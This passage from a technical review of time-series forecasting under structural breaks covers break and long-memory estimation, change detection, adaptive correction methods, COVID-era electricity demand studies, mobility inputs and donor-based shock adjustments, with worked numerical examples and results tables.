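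The opposite mistake also occurs. In simulations with two real level shifts and no long memory, the estimate of d rose to 0.38 when the analysis ignored the shifts. Nikseresht therefore estimates breaks and memory together, using daily electricity demand:

1. Start by assuming no long memory and no breaks.
2. Filter the data to remove the memory estimated so far.
3. Use dynamic programming to find the best dates for each number of breaks, and choose the number with the BIC. Refit the coefficients that all segments share, and repeat this step until the dates stop changing.
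4. Keep those breaks fixed and estimate the memory again.
5. Return to step 2 until a combination of breaks and memory repeats.

The procedure always stops, because each step improves the criterion or leaves it unchanged and there are finitely many combinations, but it may not find the best combination overall. In simulations with no breaks and d = 0.3, it found 0.1 breaks per series on average, compared with 3.3 for the method that ignored memory.

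In real electricity demand data from New England and the mid-Atlantic region served by the grid operator PJM, the method that ignored memory found six breaks in each region, the maximum allowed. The joint method found four in New England and one in PJM. It dated one of the New England breaks to September 14, 2008, with a 95% interval of September 3 to 25, which includes the date of the Lehman Brothers bankruptcy.

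### What the breaks added to the forecasts

Nikseresht's full forecasting system also models how buildings respond to temperature and how forecast errors persist. Its average percentage error for the next day's demand was 1.56% in New England and 2.13% in PJM, 15.7% and 10.3% lower than the best of ten other methods. All the methods received the actual temperatures, which a real forecaster would not have. The next table shows the error for New England over four of the nine test years when one part of the system is removed or changed.

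| Version | New England | PJM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full system | 1.53% | 2.13% |
| No breaks | 1.58% | 2.17% |
| Breaks estimated without memory | 1.65% | 2.33% |
| No online alarm | 1.53% | 2.12% |
| No model of persistent errors | 2.36% | 3.50% |

False breaks did more harm than ignoring breaks, because they shortened the training data. The online alarm made almost no difference to accuracy, because the model of persistent errors already moved the forecasts towards a new level, much as repeating the last value does.

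Long memory also delays the alarm, because a shift soon looks like another persistent error. If false alarms are at least five years apart on average, detecting a shift of one standard deviation takes, in theory, 16 days without long memory and 350 days with d = 0.3. The total extra squared error before the alarm is about the same in both cases, because the forecasts adjust to the shift before it is detected.

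In 2020 the detector raised an alarm for PJM on April 5 and dated a 3.89-gigawatt fall in demand, about 4% of the average, to March 9. On June 22 it dated the recovery to June 2. The search through past data found neither change. One likely reason is that it allowed no segment shorter than 90 days, and the slump lasted 85.

Nikseresht concludes that the alarms mainly help operators identify when demand changed and by how much. In New England, 8 of 11 alarms over nine years dated a change to within days of a documented event, usually a storm or the recovery from one.

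### Breaks close together

Short segments are a problem for every method because a few observations give only a rough estimate of a level. *Closely spaced change-point detection with an application to geopolitical shocks* (Waychal, Laha and Sinha, 2026) proposes a method called DCI for this case. DCI compares averages just before and after each date, flags the dates with the largest differences, and tests each one using only the data between the flagged dates on either side.

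In tests on simulated series with ten breaks each, some isolated and others in groups of up to four, DCI found 61% of the breaks, with 1.2 false ones per series. A kernel-based method found 75%, with 5.2 false ones per series, and the widely used PELT method found 22%, with 0.1.

Waychal and colleagues then combined five methods and applied them to 48 financial series during the 2026 conflict between the United States and Iran, which threatened oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz. For each series they calculated the share of conflict events that coincided with a break and the share of breaks that coincided with an event. The scores imply that there were nine events.

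| Series | Events with a break | Breaks with an event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fidelity energy-share fund | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Brent crude oil futures | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Dutch natural gas futures | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| US crude oil futures | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Fund of US Treasuries due within a year | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Fund of three-month US Treasury bills | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| US natural gas futures | 0.00 | 0.00 |

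The contrast between European and US gas is plausible, since Europe depends on gas shipped by sea and North American gas moves by pipeline. But Waychal and colleagues included the Treasury funds as controls because the conflict should hardly affect them, and one of these funds matched as many events as US crude oil did.

Some matches will happen by chance. If a break counts as a match when it falls within five trading days of an event, nine events with non-overlapping windows cover 99 of the year's roughly 250 trading days. A break on a random day then has about a 40% chance of matching an event. Waychal and colleagues do not state how close a match had to be, so it is hard to tell how far their scores exceed chance.

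When two events happen close together, researchers also cannot tell from the date of a break whether one or both caused it. *Detecting Structural breakpoints in natural gas and electricity wholesale prices* (2024) examined ten European markets. It matched breaks in seven of them to the European Union's package of energy measures of October 13, 2021, and breaks in seven to Gazprom's decision in the middle of the same month to stop selling at EU gas hubs.

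### Watching the model instead of the series

The CUSUM above used forecast errors because the series in the running example often stays above or below its mean for months, which would set off false alarms in a method that assumes independent values. A good model's one-step errors are close to independent. Errors also reveal a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, even when each series looks normal on its own.

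When a model is persistent, its one-step errors reflect only a small part of a shift. In the earlier example, where the mean falls by 5 and the lag coefficient is 0.95, a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and a threshold of 4 takes 77 months on average to signal the break. Errors at longer horizons show the shift more clearly, but they arrive later and are correlated because they overlap, so they need a test that allows for correlation. *Testing for a Forecast Accuracy Breakdown under Long Memory* (2024) develops such a test for errors with long memory. Applied to daily electricity prices, the test dated breaks in forecast accuracy to 2021 at two US trading hubs, Mass Hub and PJM West.

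Another option is to track feature attributions, which score how much each input contributes to a model's forecasts. García-García, Hidalgo and Sandubete (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series*, argue that a sudden rise in the score for oil prices, for example, could signal a new regime even while forecasts remain accurate. Unlike a forecast error, the rise would also point to the variable involved.

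Attributions can reveal a changed relation only if the analyst keeps refitting the model. In an AR(1) with a fixed coefficient of 0.8, lag 1 contributes 0.8 times its distance from the mean. If the true coefficient falls to 0.4, the model's attributions still use 0.8. Without refitting, they can reveal unusual inputs only.

In *Electricity Market Predictability*, Cai, Li and Wang (2025) forecast daily electricity prices in Singapore from 2018 to 2023 using models refitted over time. They measured an input's importance by setting all its values to zero and recording how much the model's fit worsened. They applied the Bai-Perron method to the monthly importance scores. The most common break date was September 2021, at the start of that year's energy crisis. A second test found a significant change in 76% of the cases with that date, though not necessarily in the same month.

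This result dates the break in hindsight, using scores for the 27 months after it. Cai and colleagues did not test whether the scores would have detected the break in 2021, or detected it sooner than the forecast errors would have. The only evidence linking the break to the energy crisis is its date.

The longer a change lasts, the larger the share of the extra error an alarm can prevent. Suppose forecasts become too high by 1.5 standard deviations, the alarm comes after 4.75 months and the forecaster then corrects the model perfectly. This prevents about 80% of the extra squared error if the shift lasts two years, but only about 20% if it lasts six months. Detection can shorten a forecast failure but cannot predict the shock, because every alarm depends on errors that have already happened.

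## Adapting after a break

Forecasters can adjust a model that no longer fits in ways that range from a simple correction, such as adding last month's error to the next forecast, to re-estimating every coefficient. All of these changes can reduce bias after a lasting shift, but some make the forecasts noisier or, if the shock was temporary, less accurate.

### Differencing a fitted model

The bias after a location shift comes from the old constant, so one remedy is to remove it. The analyst fits the AR(1) as usual, then subtracts this month's equation from next month's. The constant cancels, which leaves the forecast

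y(T) + r·(y(T) − y(T−1)).

When the constant in the running example falls from 2 to 1, the expected path of the series is 10, 9, 8.2. From 10, the differenced equation forecasts 10 and misses by 1, just as the old equation does. From 9, it forecasts 9 + 0.8·(9 − 10) = 8.2. This forecast and the later ones are right on average.

Differencing adds noise to the forecast because the latest change in the series includes last month's disturbance. The forecast error becomes e(T+1) − e(T), which has twice the variance of a single disturbance. If the disturbances have variance v and the constant changes by d, the mean squared error is v + d² for the old equation and 2·v for the differenced one. Differencing therefore has the lower mean squared error only if d² is greater than v, which is 1 here.

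| Constant falls from 2 to | Old equation | Differenced equation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 1.25 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 3.25 | 2 |

The same condition applies at longer horizons, because the bias and the extra noise build up through the lags at the same rate. After a fall from 2 to 1, the four-month-ahead forecasts from both equations have a mean squared error of 11.0.

Castle and colleagues compare such methods to insurance, and the drawback is large here because differencing also doubles the squared error in calm months. Repeating the last value increases the error much less, to 1.11 in calm months, but its forecasts lag while the series moves to its new mean. If the constant fell by 4, differencing would be more accurate from the second through the seventh month after the break, and repeating the last value would be more accurate after that.

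### Adding back recent errors

Forecasters often make an intercept correction, which adds recent errors to the next forecast. Adding the whole of the last error gives exactly the same forecast as differencing. A forecaster can also add only a fraction w of it, which gives

mean squared error = v + (1 − w)²·d² + w²·v.

When the constant falls from 2 to 1, adding half of the last error to the forecast gives a mean squared error of 1.5, compared with 2 for adding all or none of it. Adding the average of the last four errors gives 1.25, but only once all four come from after the break. One month after the break, this average removes only a quarter of the bias.

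Exponential smoothing, a related method, moves its forecast by a fraction *a* of each new error. With *a* = 0.5, its mean squared error in calm months is 1.23 in the running example.

These methods assume that the latest error will persist, so they can make forecasts less accurate when it does not. In the table, the series falls from 10 to 6 in month 1, with no other disturbances. Each cell gives the absolute forecast errors for months 2 and 3.

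| Cause of the fall | Old equation | Differenced equation | Smoothing, a = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typing error | 3.2, 0 | 7.2, 3.2 | 2, 1 |
| Fading shock | 0, 0 | 4, 0 | 1.2, 0 |
| Immediate location shift | 0.8, 0.8 | 3.2, 0 | 2, 1 |
| Constant falls by 4 | 4, 4 | 0, 0 | 5.2, 5.2 |

After a typing error, the differenced equation forecasts 2.8 for month 2 and 13.2 for month 3, although the series is back at 10. Preliminary statistics carry a similar risk. The differenced equation multiplies an error in the latest figure by 1.8, while the old equation multiplies it by only 0.8.

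### UK output and unemployment after 2008

Castle and colleagues tried these corrections on two British series. They forecast annual GDP growth each quarter from 2008 to early or mid-2011, and the unemployment rate each year from 2009 to 2014. The table shows the root mean squared error of the one-step-ahead forecasts, in percentage points.

| Series and model | Original | Corrected or differenced |
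| --- | --- | --- |
| GDP growth, autoregression | 1.65 | 0.98 |
| GDP growth, VAR | 2.04 | 1.14 |
| Unemployment, VAR | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| Unemployment, equilibrium-correction model | 1.08 | 1.37 |

The recession shifted GDP growth, and correcting the autoregression cut its average error from −1.13 points to −0.10. The unemployment models included interest rates and had little bias to remove, so correcting them mostly added noise. When unemployment did shift, in 1944–49 and 1975–80, the corrected and differenced forecasts were better.

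Castle and colleagues also tried smoother versions for GDP that averaged growth over the last two or four quarters. These had errors of 1.35 and 1.80 respectively, probably because the averages adjusted too slowly to changes in growth. All the GDP forecasts used figures published in July 2011. A forecaster at the time would have had only preliminary figures, so the gains in practice might have been smaller.

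### How much old data to keep

Another remedy is to refit the model on recent data. Soon after a break, this leaves few observations. Adding some from before the break makes the estimates less noisy but biases them.

Suppose an analyst has five observations from after a break and wants to estimate the new mean. The observations vary independently around the mean with variance 1. If the analyst adds n observations from before the break and averages them all,

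mean squared error of the estimate = (n·shift/(5 + n))² + 1/(5 + n).

| Pre-break observations added | Shift of 0.5 | Shift of 1 | Shift of 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.174 | 0.194 | 0.278 |
| 3 | 0.160 | 0.266 | 0.688 |
| 10 | 0.178 | 0.511 | 1.844 |
| 50 | 0.225 | 0.845 | 3.324 |

If the shift was 0.5, adding three old observations gives the best estimate. If it was larger than about 1.1, adding even one makes the estimate worse.

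This assumes that every observation gets equal weight. If a long history has established the old mean precisely, the best estimate is a weighted average of the old mean and the average of the new observations. The weight on the old mean is 0.2/(0.2 + shift²), or 44% for a shift of 0.5 and 5% for a shift of 2. The mean squared errors are 0.111 and 0.190, lower than with any choice of window. But the analyst has to estimate the size of the shift from the same five observations.

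Simpler schemes can be used without knowing the size or date of the shift. One multiplies an observation's weight by a constant such as 0.9 for each month of age. Another averages forecasts from models fitted to windows of different lengths, so recent observations affect every forecast and old ones affect only a few.

*Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) shows that including pre-break data can be optimal in regressions whose inputs are unrelated to the disturbances. Autoregressions do not meet this condition because every lag contains earlier disturbances, so least squares tends to underestimate the lag coefficient in short samples. In Pesaran and Timmermann's earlier simulations, with a true coefficient of 0.9, the average estimate was 0.53 from 10 observations, 0.70 from 20 and 0.86 from 100.

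Data from before the break can offset this underestimate. When the coefficient fell from 0.9 to 0.6, adding three pre-break observations reduced the bias in its estimate, even with 100 post-break observations. When the disturbances became larger, using all the pre-break data worked best because those data were less noisy.

Long windows also gave the most accurate forecasts after the mean shifted by 1, so Pesaran and Timmermann concluded that using the whole history is hard to improve on for breaks of that size. But with a lag coefficient of 0.9, such a shift changes the constant by only 0.1, so the old equation's one-step bias is small compared with disturbances of standard deviation 1. The result does not justify keeping old data after a large break or when forecasting far ahead.

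An uncertain break date makes it harder to choose a window. Altansukh and Osborn (2021), in *Using structural break inference for forecasting time series*, propose averaging over the plausible dates:

1. Test for a break and calculate a 95% confidence set for its date.
2. For each date in the set, fit the model to the data after that date and make a forecast.
3. Average the forecasts.

After a large break, the set of possible break dates is usually narrow and the forecasts use almost only post-break data, while a small break widens the set and lets in more pre-break data. This method typically performed well against others in simulations and for US productivity growth when the set came from a likelihood-ratio test. However, Altansukh and Osborn required every estimation window to contain at least 10% of the sample, so with ten years of monthly data, the method could not rely only on post-break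 data until about a year after the break.

### Tracking the coefficients

A Kalman filter can bridge gaps in the data, and it can also update a model's coefficients without refitting the model. To track the constant in the running example, the filter moves its estimate by a fraction K = P/(P + v) of each new forecast error, where P is now the variance of the estimated constant. A K of 1 would give the full intercept correction. After years of calm, P may be only 0.01, so K is about 1% and the filter barely responds to a break.

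A forecaster who knows that a break has occurred can add 1 to P, the variance of the filter's estimate. The gain K then jumps to about 1/2, so the filter responds strongly at first. Over the next three months K falls to 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, and the filter averages out the noise. After four months, the estimate has moved about 80% of the way to the new level. If the constant fell from 2 to 1, the next forecast has a mean squared error of about 1.2, compared with 2 for differencing.

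### French electricity demand in lockdown

France's first lockdown caused a large break in electricity demand on a known date. In *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020) tested several ways of updating an additive model, the kind the electricity company EDF used as its main forecasting tool. An additive model sums separate effects, some of them smooth curves. The inputs included temperature, time of year, type of day, and demand one day and one week earlier. The researchers fitted a separate model for each half-hour of the day, using data from January 2012 to August 2019.

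They compared the following methods:

- **Kalman filter:** This keeps the shape of each effect fixed but updates a constant and nine multipliers. The static version assumes that these coefficients never change, while the dynamic version lets them drift. A further variant of each greatly increases the variance of the coefficients at the start of the lockdown.
- **Fine-tuning:** This starts from the old coefficients and takes 50 to 100 small steps that reduce the errors on lockdown data. Stopping early keeps the model from fitting those few days too closely.
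- **Transfer from Italy:** Italy locked down a week earlier. The researchers fine-tuned an Italian model, scaled the changes in its coefficients to the size of French demand, and added them to the French model.

The table shows average percentage errors. The first test period runs from September 1, 2019 to March 15, 2020, the second to April 15 and the third to June 7. A dash means the method applied only from the lockdown onwards.

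| Method | Before lockdown | First month | Following weeks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original additive model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| With an ARIMA model of its errors | 1.34% | 4.28% | 2.65% |
| Multipliers refitted with more weight on recent data | 1.26% | 3.94% | 1.97% |
| Static Kalman filter | 1.38% | 4.81% | 2.85% |
| Static Kalman filter with break | – | 2.79% | 1.59% |
| Dynamic Kalman filter | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
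| Dynamic Kalman filter with break | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Fine-tuned | – | 2.78% | 1.80% |
| Transfer from Italy | – | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| Transfer from Italy, then fine-tuned | – | 2.81% | 1.72% |
| Every day treated as a Saturday | 8.33% | 6.09% | 8.40% |
| Weighted combination without the Saturday model | 1.28% | 3.01% | 1.44% |
| Weighted combination with the Saturday model | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

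Supplying the date of the break improved the filter more than letting its coefficients drift. When both were given the date, the static and dynamic filters were almost equally accurate. The researchers set the date themselves, so these results do not reflect the delay of waiting for an alarm.

Unlike differencing, the adaptive methods did not visibly reduce accuracy in calm times. The dynamic filter was slightly more accurate than the original model even before the lockdown. But no method restored normal accuracy at once, and the lowest error in the first month was still nearly twice the pre-lockdown level.

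The Italian data helped only at the start. On March 16 and 17, the root mean squared error was 1,984 megawatts with the transferred changes, 2,674 with the dynamic filter and break, and 3,005 with the original model. The transferred changes later became misleading because Italian demand recovered faster than French demand.

The Saturday model was poor on its own but improved the combination in the first month. It forecast too little demand while the others forecast too much, so their errors partly cancelled. Once the other models had adapted, including the Saturday model slightly increased the combination's error.

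Fine-tuning also showed which part of the model had failed. In the evening model the researchers examined, only the lag coefficients changed noticeably. The coefficient on the previous day's demand fell on working days, especially Mondays. The old model predicted a strong rise in demand from Sunday to Monday, but during lockdown every day's demand resembled a Saturday's.

All the methods used actual temperatures instead of weather forecasts. This makes the comparison cleaner but probably understates the errors a grid operator would have faced.

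### Correcting the old model with a random forest

*Hierarchical transfer learning with applications for electricity load forecasting* (2021) left a similar French model unchanged and trained a random forest to predict its errors. The forecast is the old model's output plus the forest's correction. From March 16, the researchers retrained the forest daily on the data since that date.

The forest cannot forecast outside the range of its training targets, so it benefits from being combined with the old model. The old model predicts the main response to weather and season, and the forest only has to predict a fairly small correction.

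| Method | Lockdown, to May 11 | May 12 to September 17 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old model | 4.82% | 1.84% |
| With forest correction | 2.41% | 1.03% |
| Best combination of regional forecasts in each period | 2.08% | 0.91% |

The correction halved the error during the lockdown. The forest also received data on people's movements and government restrictions, so adaptation may not explain the whole gain. The two best regional combinations used different methods. One had an error of 2.56% during the lockdown and 0.91% after it. It required all regions to use the same weights, which worked badly while the pandemic was affecting them differently.

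The old model also became more accurate after the lockdown, as demand moved back towards its usual pattern. An update that discards everything learned before a shock can therefore make forecasts worse when the shock ends.

### Networks that keep learning

In online learning, a neural network adjusts all its weights slightly after each new observation. The main risk is that recent data overwrite older patterns that may return. Continual learning methods are meant to prevent this. FSNet, for example, combines fast adaptation to new data with a way of retaining what it learned before.

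Prabowo, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating Out-of-Distribution Electricity Load Forecasting during COVID-19*, compared these approaches on hourly electricity use in 13 building complexes in Melbourne. They trained each model on the first three months of data, then either left it unchanged or updated it every hour. The table shows average absolute errors in kilowatt-hours for one complex, which used 160 kilowatt-hours on average. These models received no mobility or temperature data.

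| Model | Before first lockdown | First lockdown | Second lockdown | After second lockdown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FSNet | 5.8 | 13.6 | 11.8 | 9.1 |
| N-BEATS, updated hourly | 7.9 | 15.7 | 16.5 | 13.8 |
| N-BEATS, unchanged | 11.7 | 87.4 | 83.1 | 61.6 |
| Random forest, unchanged | 21.4 | 192.5 | 182.9 | 134.9 |
| Last hour repeated | 53.7 | 50.6 | 40.1 | 65.9 |

Before the lockdown, the unchanged N-BEATS network was far more accurate than a forecast that repeated the last hour's value. During the lockdown, N-BEATS and every other model that was no longer being updated were far less accurate than that forecast.

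FSNet was the best method for 12 of the 13 complexes, with errors about 35% below those of the next-best method on average. But the benchmark compares models updated hourly with models that go without updates, sometimes for more than two years. An ordinary business would probably refit its model every few months, which might achieve much of the same gain.

Updating also has to be fast enough to reduce errors after a break. For the complex in the table, a VAR had identical errors with and without online learning. The researchers chose each model's learning rate using a single month soon after training, well before the pandemic. A rate that suits calm data may be too low after a break.

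For nine of the 13 complexes, the best method's absolute error was larger before the pandemic than in any later period. Electricity use varied less in lockdown, which made it easier to forecast once a model had adapted.

### Feeding errors back into a network

*TEFL* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a neural version of the intercept correction. It adds a small network that turns recent forecast errors into a correction to the main forecast. The network's weights stay fixed after training, but it takes each new error as input. It can learn to correct for only part of an error, or to treat errors at different horizons differently.

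Multi-step forecasts complicate this, because the outcomes arrive gradually. After issuing a 96-step forecast, the forecaster has to wait 96 steps to know all its errors. TEFL therefore uses the errors of the forecast made one full horizon earlier. Training has two stages:

1. Train the main network alone, with a penalty that discourages purely random errors, so that they contain a pattern to learn from.
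2. Train both networks together on consecutive stretches of data. The main network forecasts a stretch whose outcomes are already known, and the small network uses those errors to correct the next forecast.

Huang and colleagues added TEFL to five forecasting models and tested them on ten datasets, with horizons from 96 to 720 steps. Average absolute errors fell by 2.3% (exchange rates) to 13.6% (solar power).

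They then altered three of the datasets and retrained all the models on the altered data. In one test they added 30 artificial shocks to each dataset, and in another they added a steadily growing shift to the second half of each. The table shows how much TEFL reduced the average absolute error.

| Dataset | Original data | With shocks | With growing shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity transformer 1 | 5.4% | 8.1% | 13.0% |
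| Electricity transformer 2 | 6.0% | 10.5% | 15.7% |
| Weather | 4.7% | 10.6% | 19.5% |

The gains varied between models. On the second transformer dataset with shocks, TEFL cut the error of the linear model DLinear by 25%, but that of iTransformer by only 5%. Some of the improvement may also come from extra history, because the main network takes 96 past values as input, while the errors also depend on earlier ones.

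The shape of the artificial shocks favours TEFL. Each shock shrinks linearly to zero over 192 steps, so one that starts at 4 has fallen to 2 after 96 steps and will reach zero at the end of the next 96-step forecast. Recent errors therefore reveal both the shock's remaining size and its rate of decline, and the training data contain the same pattern. A closure that ends suddenly or a permanent shift in level could produce similar recent errors but would need a different correction.

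## Auxiliary inputs that carry news of the break

Differencing, refitting and error feedback can only correct a model after its forecasts have gone wrong. An auxiliary input, which is any variable other than the target series' own past values, may indicate a shock earlier. For example, a hotel can learn from a government announcement that the border will close on Monday, which its booking history cannot show.

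An input has to meet three conditions to be useful:

1. It moves with the shock or before it.
2. The forecaster has its value at the forecast origin.
3. The forecaster can estimate its effect on the target series.

Estimating the effect is usually the hardest part, because large shocks are rare. In a regression on one input, the coefficient b has

standard error = σ / √(sum of squared deviations of the input from its average),

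where σ is the standard deviation of the disturbances. For the closure indicator in the earlier tourist-arrivals example, this sum is zero, so the regression cannot estimate b. Other models have the same problem. A decision tree cannot split on a constant column. In a neural network, training does not update the first-layer weights on an input that is always zero, so they keep their random starting values unless a penalty shrinks them. When the border closes, the network either ignores the closure or changes its forecast by an arbitrary amount.

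An input that varied only slightly in the past data is also risky. Suppose 100 days of data include an index of people's movements with a standard deviation of 2 points, and σ is 1. The standard error of b is then 0.05 per point. On a day when the index is 2 points below average, an error of that size in b shifts the forecast by about 0.1. In a lockdown that cuts the index by 60 points, the same error shifts the forecast by about 3, even if the effect stays proportional.

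### Mobility and electricity demand in 2020

Phone data on people's movements seemed a promising input when lockdowns changed electricity demand. Chen, Yang and Zhang (2020), in *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, used two such sources. Google's index compared activity in six kinds of place, including shops, workplaces and homes, with its median from January 3 to February 6, 2020. Apple's index compared the number of requests for directions with the number on January 13. In Boston, demand and both indices fell sharply in March.

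The mobility data covered only a few months, and most pandemic readings within a region were low. Chen and colleagues therefore pooled data from regions that locked down and reopened at different times, which gave them more combinations of mobility and demand. For each group of similar regions, such as four US metropolitan areas, they trained networks that shared their first three layers but had separate final layers. The shared layers learned from every region in the group, and the final layers adjusted the result to local conditions.

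The table shows average percentage errors for day-ahead forecasts from May 1 to 15, 2020. The original network used data from 2018 and 2019, and the others used data from February 15 to April 30, 2020.

| Region | Original | Retrained | With mobility | With mobility and pooling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seattle | 15.0% | 7.6% | 6.5% | 2.3% |
| Boston | 6.6% | 15.3% | 4.4% | 2.9% |
| New York | 12.9% | 15.6% | 6.3% | 5.2% |
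| Germany | 7.7% | 7.8% | 6.2% | 4.5% |
| France | 22.7% | 8.3% | 5.9% | 4.1% |
| Average of 12 regions | 11.4% | 11.3% | 5.4% | 3.1% |

Adding mobility data halved the retrained network's average error. Pooling reduced it further, but Chen and colleagues did not test pooling without mobility data, so part of that further gain may come from having more data. The retrained network was also a weak benchmark. It did worse than the original in seven of the 12 regions, probably because 11 weeks of data were too few for a network of that size. In France, Obst and colleagues used a Kalman filter that was given information about the lockdown but no mobility data, and its error was 1.6% from mid-April to early June. The two tests differed in dates and weather data, but the difference in error suggests that mobility data improve a forecast less when the model already adapts well.

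### Mobility, prices and case counts

Ruan, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems*, compared mobility with electricity price and confirmed cases as inputs for New York City. They kept each original model and added a linear correction based on the previous day's value of one input. The table shows average percentage errors from March 21 to June 30, 2020.

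| Input to the correction | Neural network | Random forest | Support vector machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 8.6% | 8.2% | 10.8% |
| No correction, model updated | 8.7% | 8.2% | 10.7% |
| Price | 6.2% | 6.6% | 7.3% |
| Case counts | 7.3% | 8.9% | 6.9% |
| Mobility | 5.3% | 6.2% | 6.8% |

Mobility data gave the lowest errors with all three models, but those errors were still well above the 2.8% to 4.5% recorded before March 21. Adding case counts made the random forest less accurate. Cases rose and fell with the epidemic and the amount of testing, while the stay-at-home order kept demand low for weeks, so the relation between cases and demand was unstable.

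Some of the gain may not come from the inputs. A linear correction normally includes a constant, which can remove an average error by itself, as an intercept correction does. Ruan and colleagues did not report results for a correction with only a constant, so how much the mobility data adds beyond the constant is unknown.

Wang and Wang (2021), in *Improving Load Forecast in Energy Markets During COVID-19*, obtained less favourable results for New York State. They used three types of neural network to forecast demand for the ten weeks from the stay-at-home order of March 22. Their benchmark was trained on all the earlier data. They also tried training only on earlier weekends, since demand under lockdown resembled weekend demand. Finally, they added each new week to the weekend data and gave the networks weather, mobility or case counts as an auxiliary input.

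| Training data and auxiliary input | Fully connected | LSTM | GRU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All earlier days, weather | 4.5% | 5.3% | 4.9% |
| Earlier weekends, weather | 4.0% | 3.9% | 4.1% |
| Weekends and new weeks, weather | 4.1% | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Weekends and new weeks, mobility | 4.8% | 5.2% | 5.3% |
| Weekends and new weeks, case counts | 7.2% | 5.4% | 8.1% |

Wang and Wang compare every result with the LSTM's benchmark error of 5.3%, which leads them to conclude that mobility data helped slightly. Measured against each network's own benchmark, mobility helped only the LSTM, reducing its error by just 0.1 percentage points. Case counts increased the error of all three networks. The experiment used mobility and case counts in place of weather, so it does not show whether adding mobility to weather would help.

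Choosing suitable old data worked better than adding either mobility or case counts as an input, and it worked from the first day. Wang and Wang filled both inputs with zeros for the years before the pandemic, so the networks could not learn their effects until the first week of lockdown was over.

### Today's mobility or tomorrow's

The date of a mobility reading strongly affects how useful it appears. Suppose a lockdown cuts mobility by 50 points on Monday, and demand falls by 0.2 per point, or 10 in total. A model given Monday's mobility forecasts Monday's demand correctly, but that reading is not available on Sunday. A model using Sunday's mobility misses the whole fall. From Tuesday onwards, the previous day's mobility is almost as useful as the same day's.

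Chen and colleagues used the current day's mobility to forecast the next day, and Ruan and colleagues used the previous day's, so neither study used future mobility data. However, a forecaster who issues tomorrow's forecast at noon does not yet have complete mobility data for today. Wang and Wang shifted the weather data by a day to stand in for weather forecasts, but they do not describe a similar adjustment for mobility.

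Chen and colleagues tested their models more than a month after most lockdowns began, and Ruan and colleagues started two weeks after New York's emergency order. Their results therefore show that mobility data helped models follow demand during a lockdown, but not that it helped them forecast the initial fall.

### Event indicators

An announced closure can enter a model as an indicator. The *postshock* software package for forecasting after shocks (Wang and Eck, 2026) provides three shapes for this indicator. The table shows how each shape affects the running example (c = 2, r = 0.8, mean 10) if its coefficient is −1 and the event starts in month 1.

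| Shape | Months when it equals 1 | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Point | 1 | 9 | 9.2 | 9.36 | 9.49 | 9.59 |
| Window | 1 to 3 | 9 | 8.2 | 7.56 | 8.05 | 8.44 |
| Step | 1 onwards | 9 | 8.2 | 7.56 | 7.05 | 6.64 |

The lags spread each effect over later months, so the series recovers gradually after the window closes. The step has the same effect as the earlier fall in the constant from 2 to 1.

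Indicators are good forecasting inputs for events that recur, such as Christmas, because the model can estimate the usual effect from many examples. An indicator for a single past event can remove that event's effect from the training data, but it can't predict the size of the next event. A forecaster who reuses the coefficient from a 2020 closure for a new closure assumes that both have the same effect. Wang and Eck's package therefore sets the indicators for past events to zero in the forecast period.

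### Borrowing the effects of similar shocks

When the target series has no comparable shock in its past, other series might. Wang and Eck build on a method that Lin and Eck proposed in 2021. It estimates the effects of completed shocks on other series, called donors, and adds a weighted average of them to the forecast:

adjusted forecast = ordinary forecast + w1·a1 + w2·a2 + … + wJ·aJ,

where each a is the estimated effect on one donor and each w is its weight. To estimate a, the analyst fits a model to the donor series with an indicator for the period just after its shock. By default, the weights are never negative and add up to one. The package chooses them so that the weighted average of the donors' characteristics before their shocks is as close as possible to the target's.

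Suppose a region with 10,000 visitors a month is about to close its border to some countries. An analyst finds three regions of similar size that have already done the same.

| Region | Visitors from abroad | Visitors arriving by air | Effect, thousands | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Donor A | 60% | 70% | −5 | 0.5 |
| Donor B | 40% | 90% | −3 | 0.3 |
| Donor C | 30% | 50% | −1 | 0.2 |
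| Target | 48% | 72% | to forecast | |

The weights reproduce the target's characteristics exactly, since 0.5·60 + 0.3·40 + 0.2·30 = 48, and the same sum for air travel gives 72. The combined effect is

0.5·(−5) + 0.3·(−3) + 0.2·(−1) = −3.6,

which lowers the forecast from 10 to 6.4. With equal weights, the effect would be −3 and the forecast 7.

Borrowing from donors works best when the effects of such shocks are similar. Suppose the effects average −3 with a standard deviation of 2. An unadjusted forecast then has an expected squared error of 3² + 2² = 13, before adding ordinary disturbances. Adjusting the forecast by the average effect across three donors reduces this to 2² + 2²/3 = 5.3. If the average effect were only −1, the adjustment would slightly increase the error, from 5 to 5.3.

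Wang and Eck's package adds the same amount to the forecast at every horizon. If the shock in the example fades through the lags, the right forecasts for the first three months are 6.4, 7.12 and 7.70, but the package would give 6.4 for all three.

Wang and Eck apply the method to three financial examples, each with one forecast date. The last row of the table gives the typical size of a daily move in a fund of US financial shares, calculated as the square root of the forecast variance.

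| Forecast | No donors | Matched weights | Equal weights | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ConocoPhillips share price, March 9, 2020 | 44.73 | 39.11 | 39.75 | 34.07 |
| Apple share price, November 11, 2020 | 116.05 | 117.13 | 116.93 | 119.49 |
| Financial fund, day after the 2016 US election | 0.8% | 3.9% | 3.6% | 4.2% |

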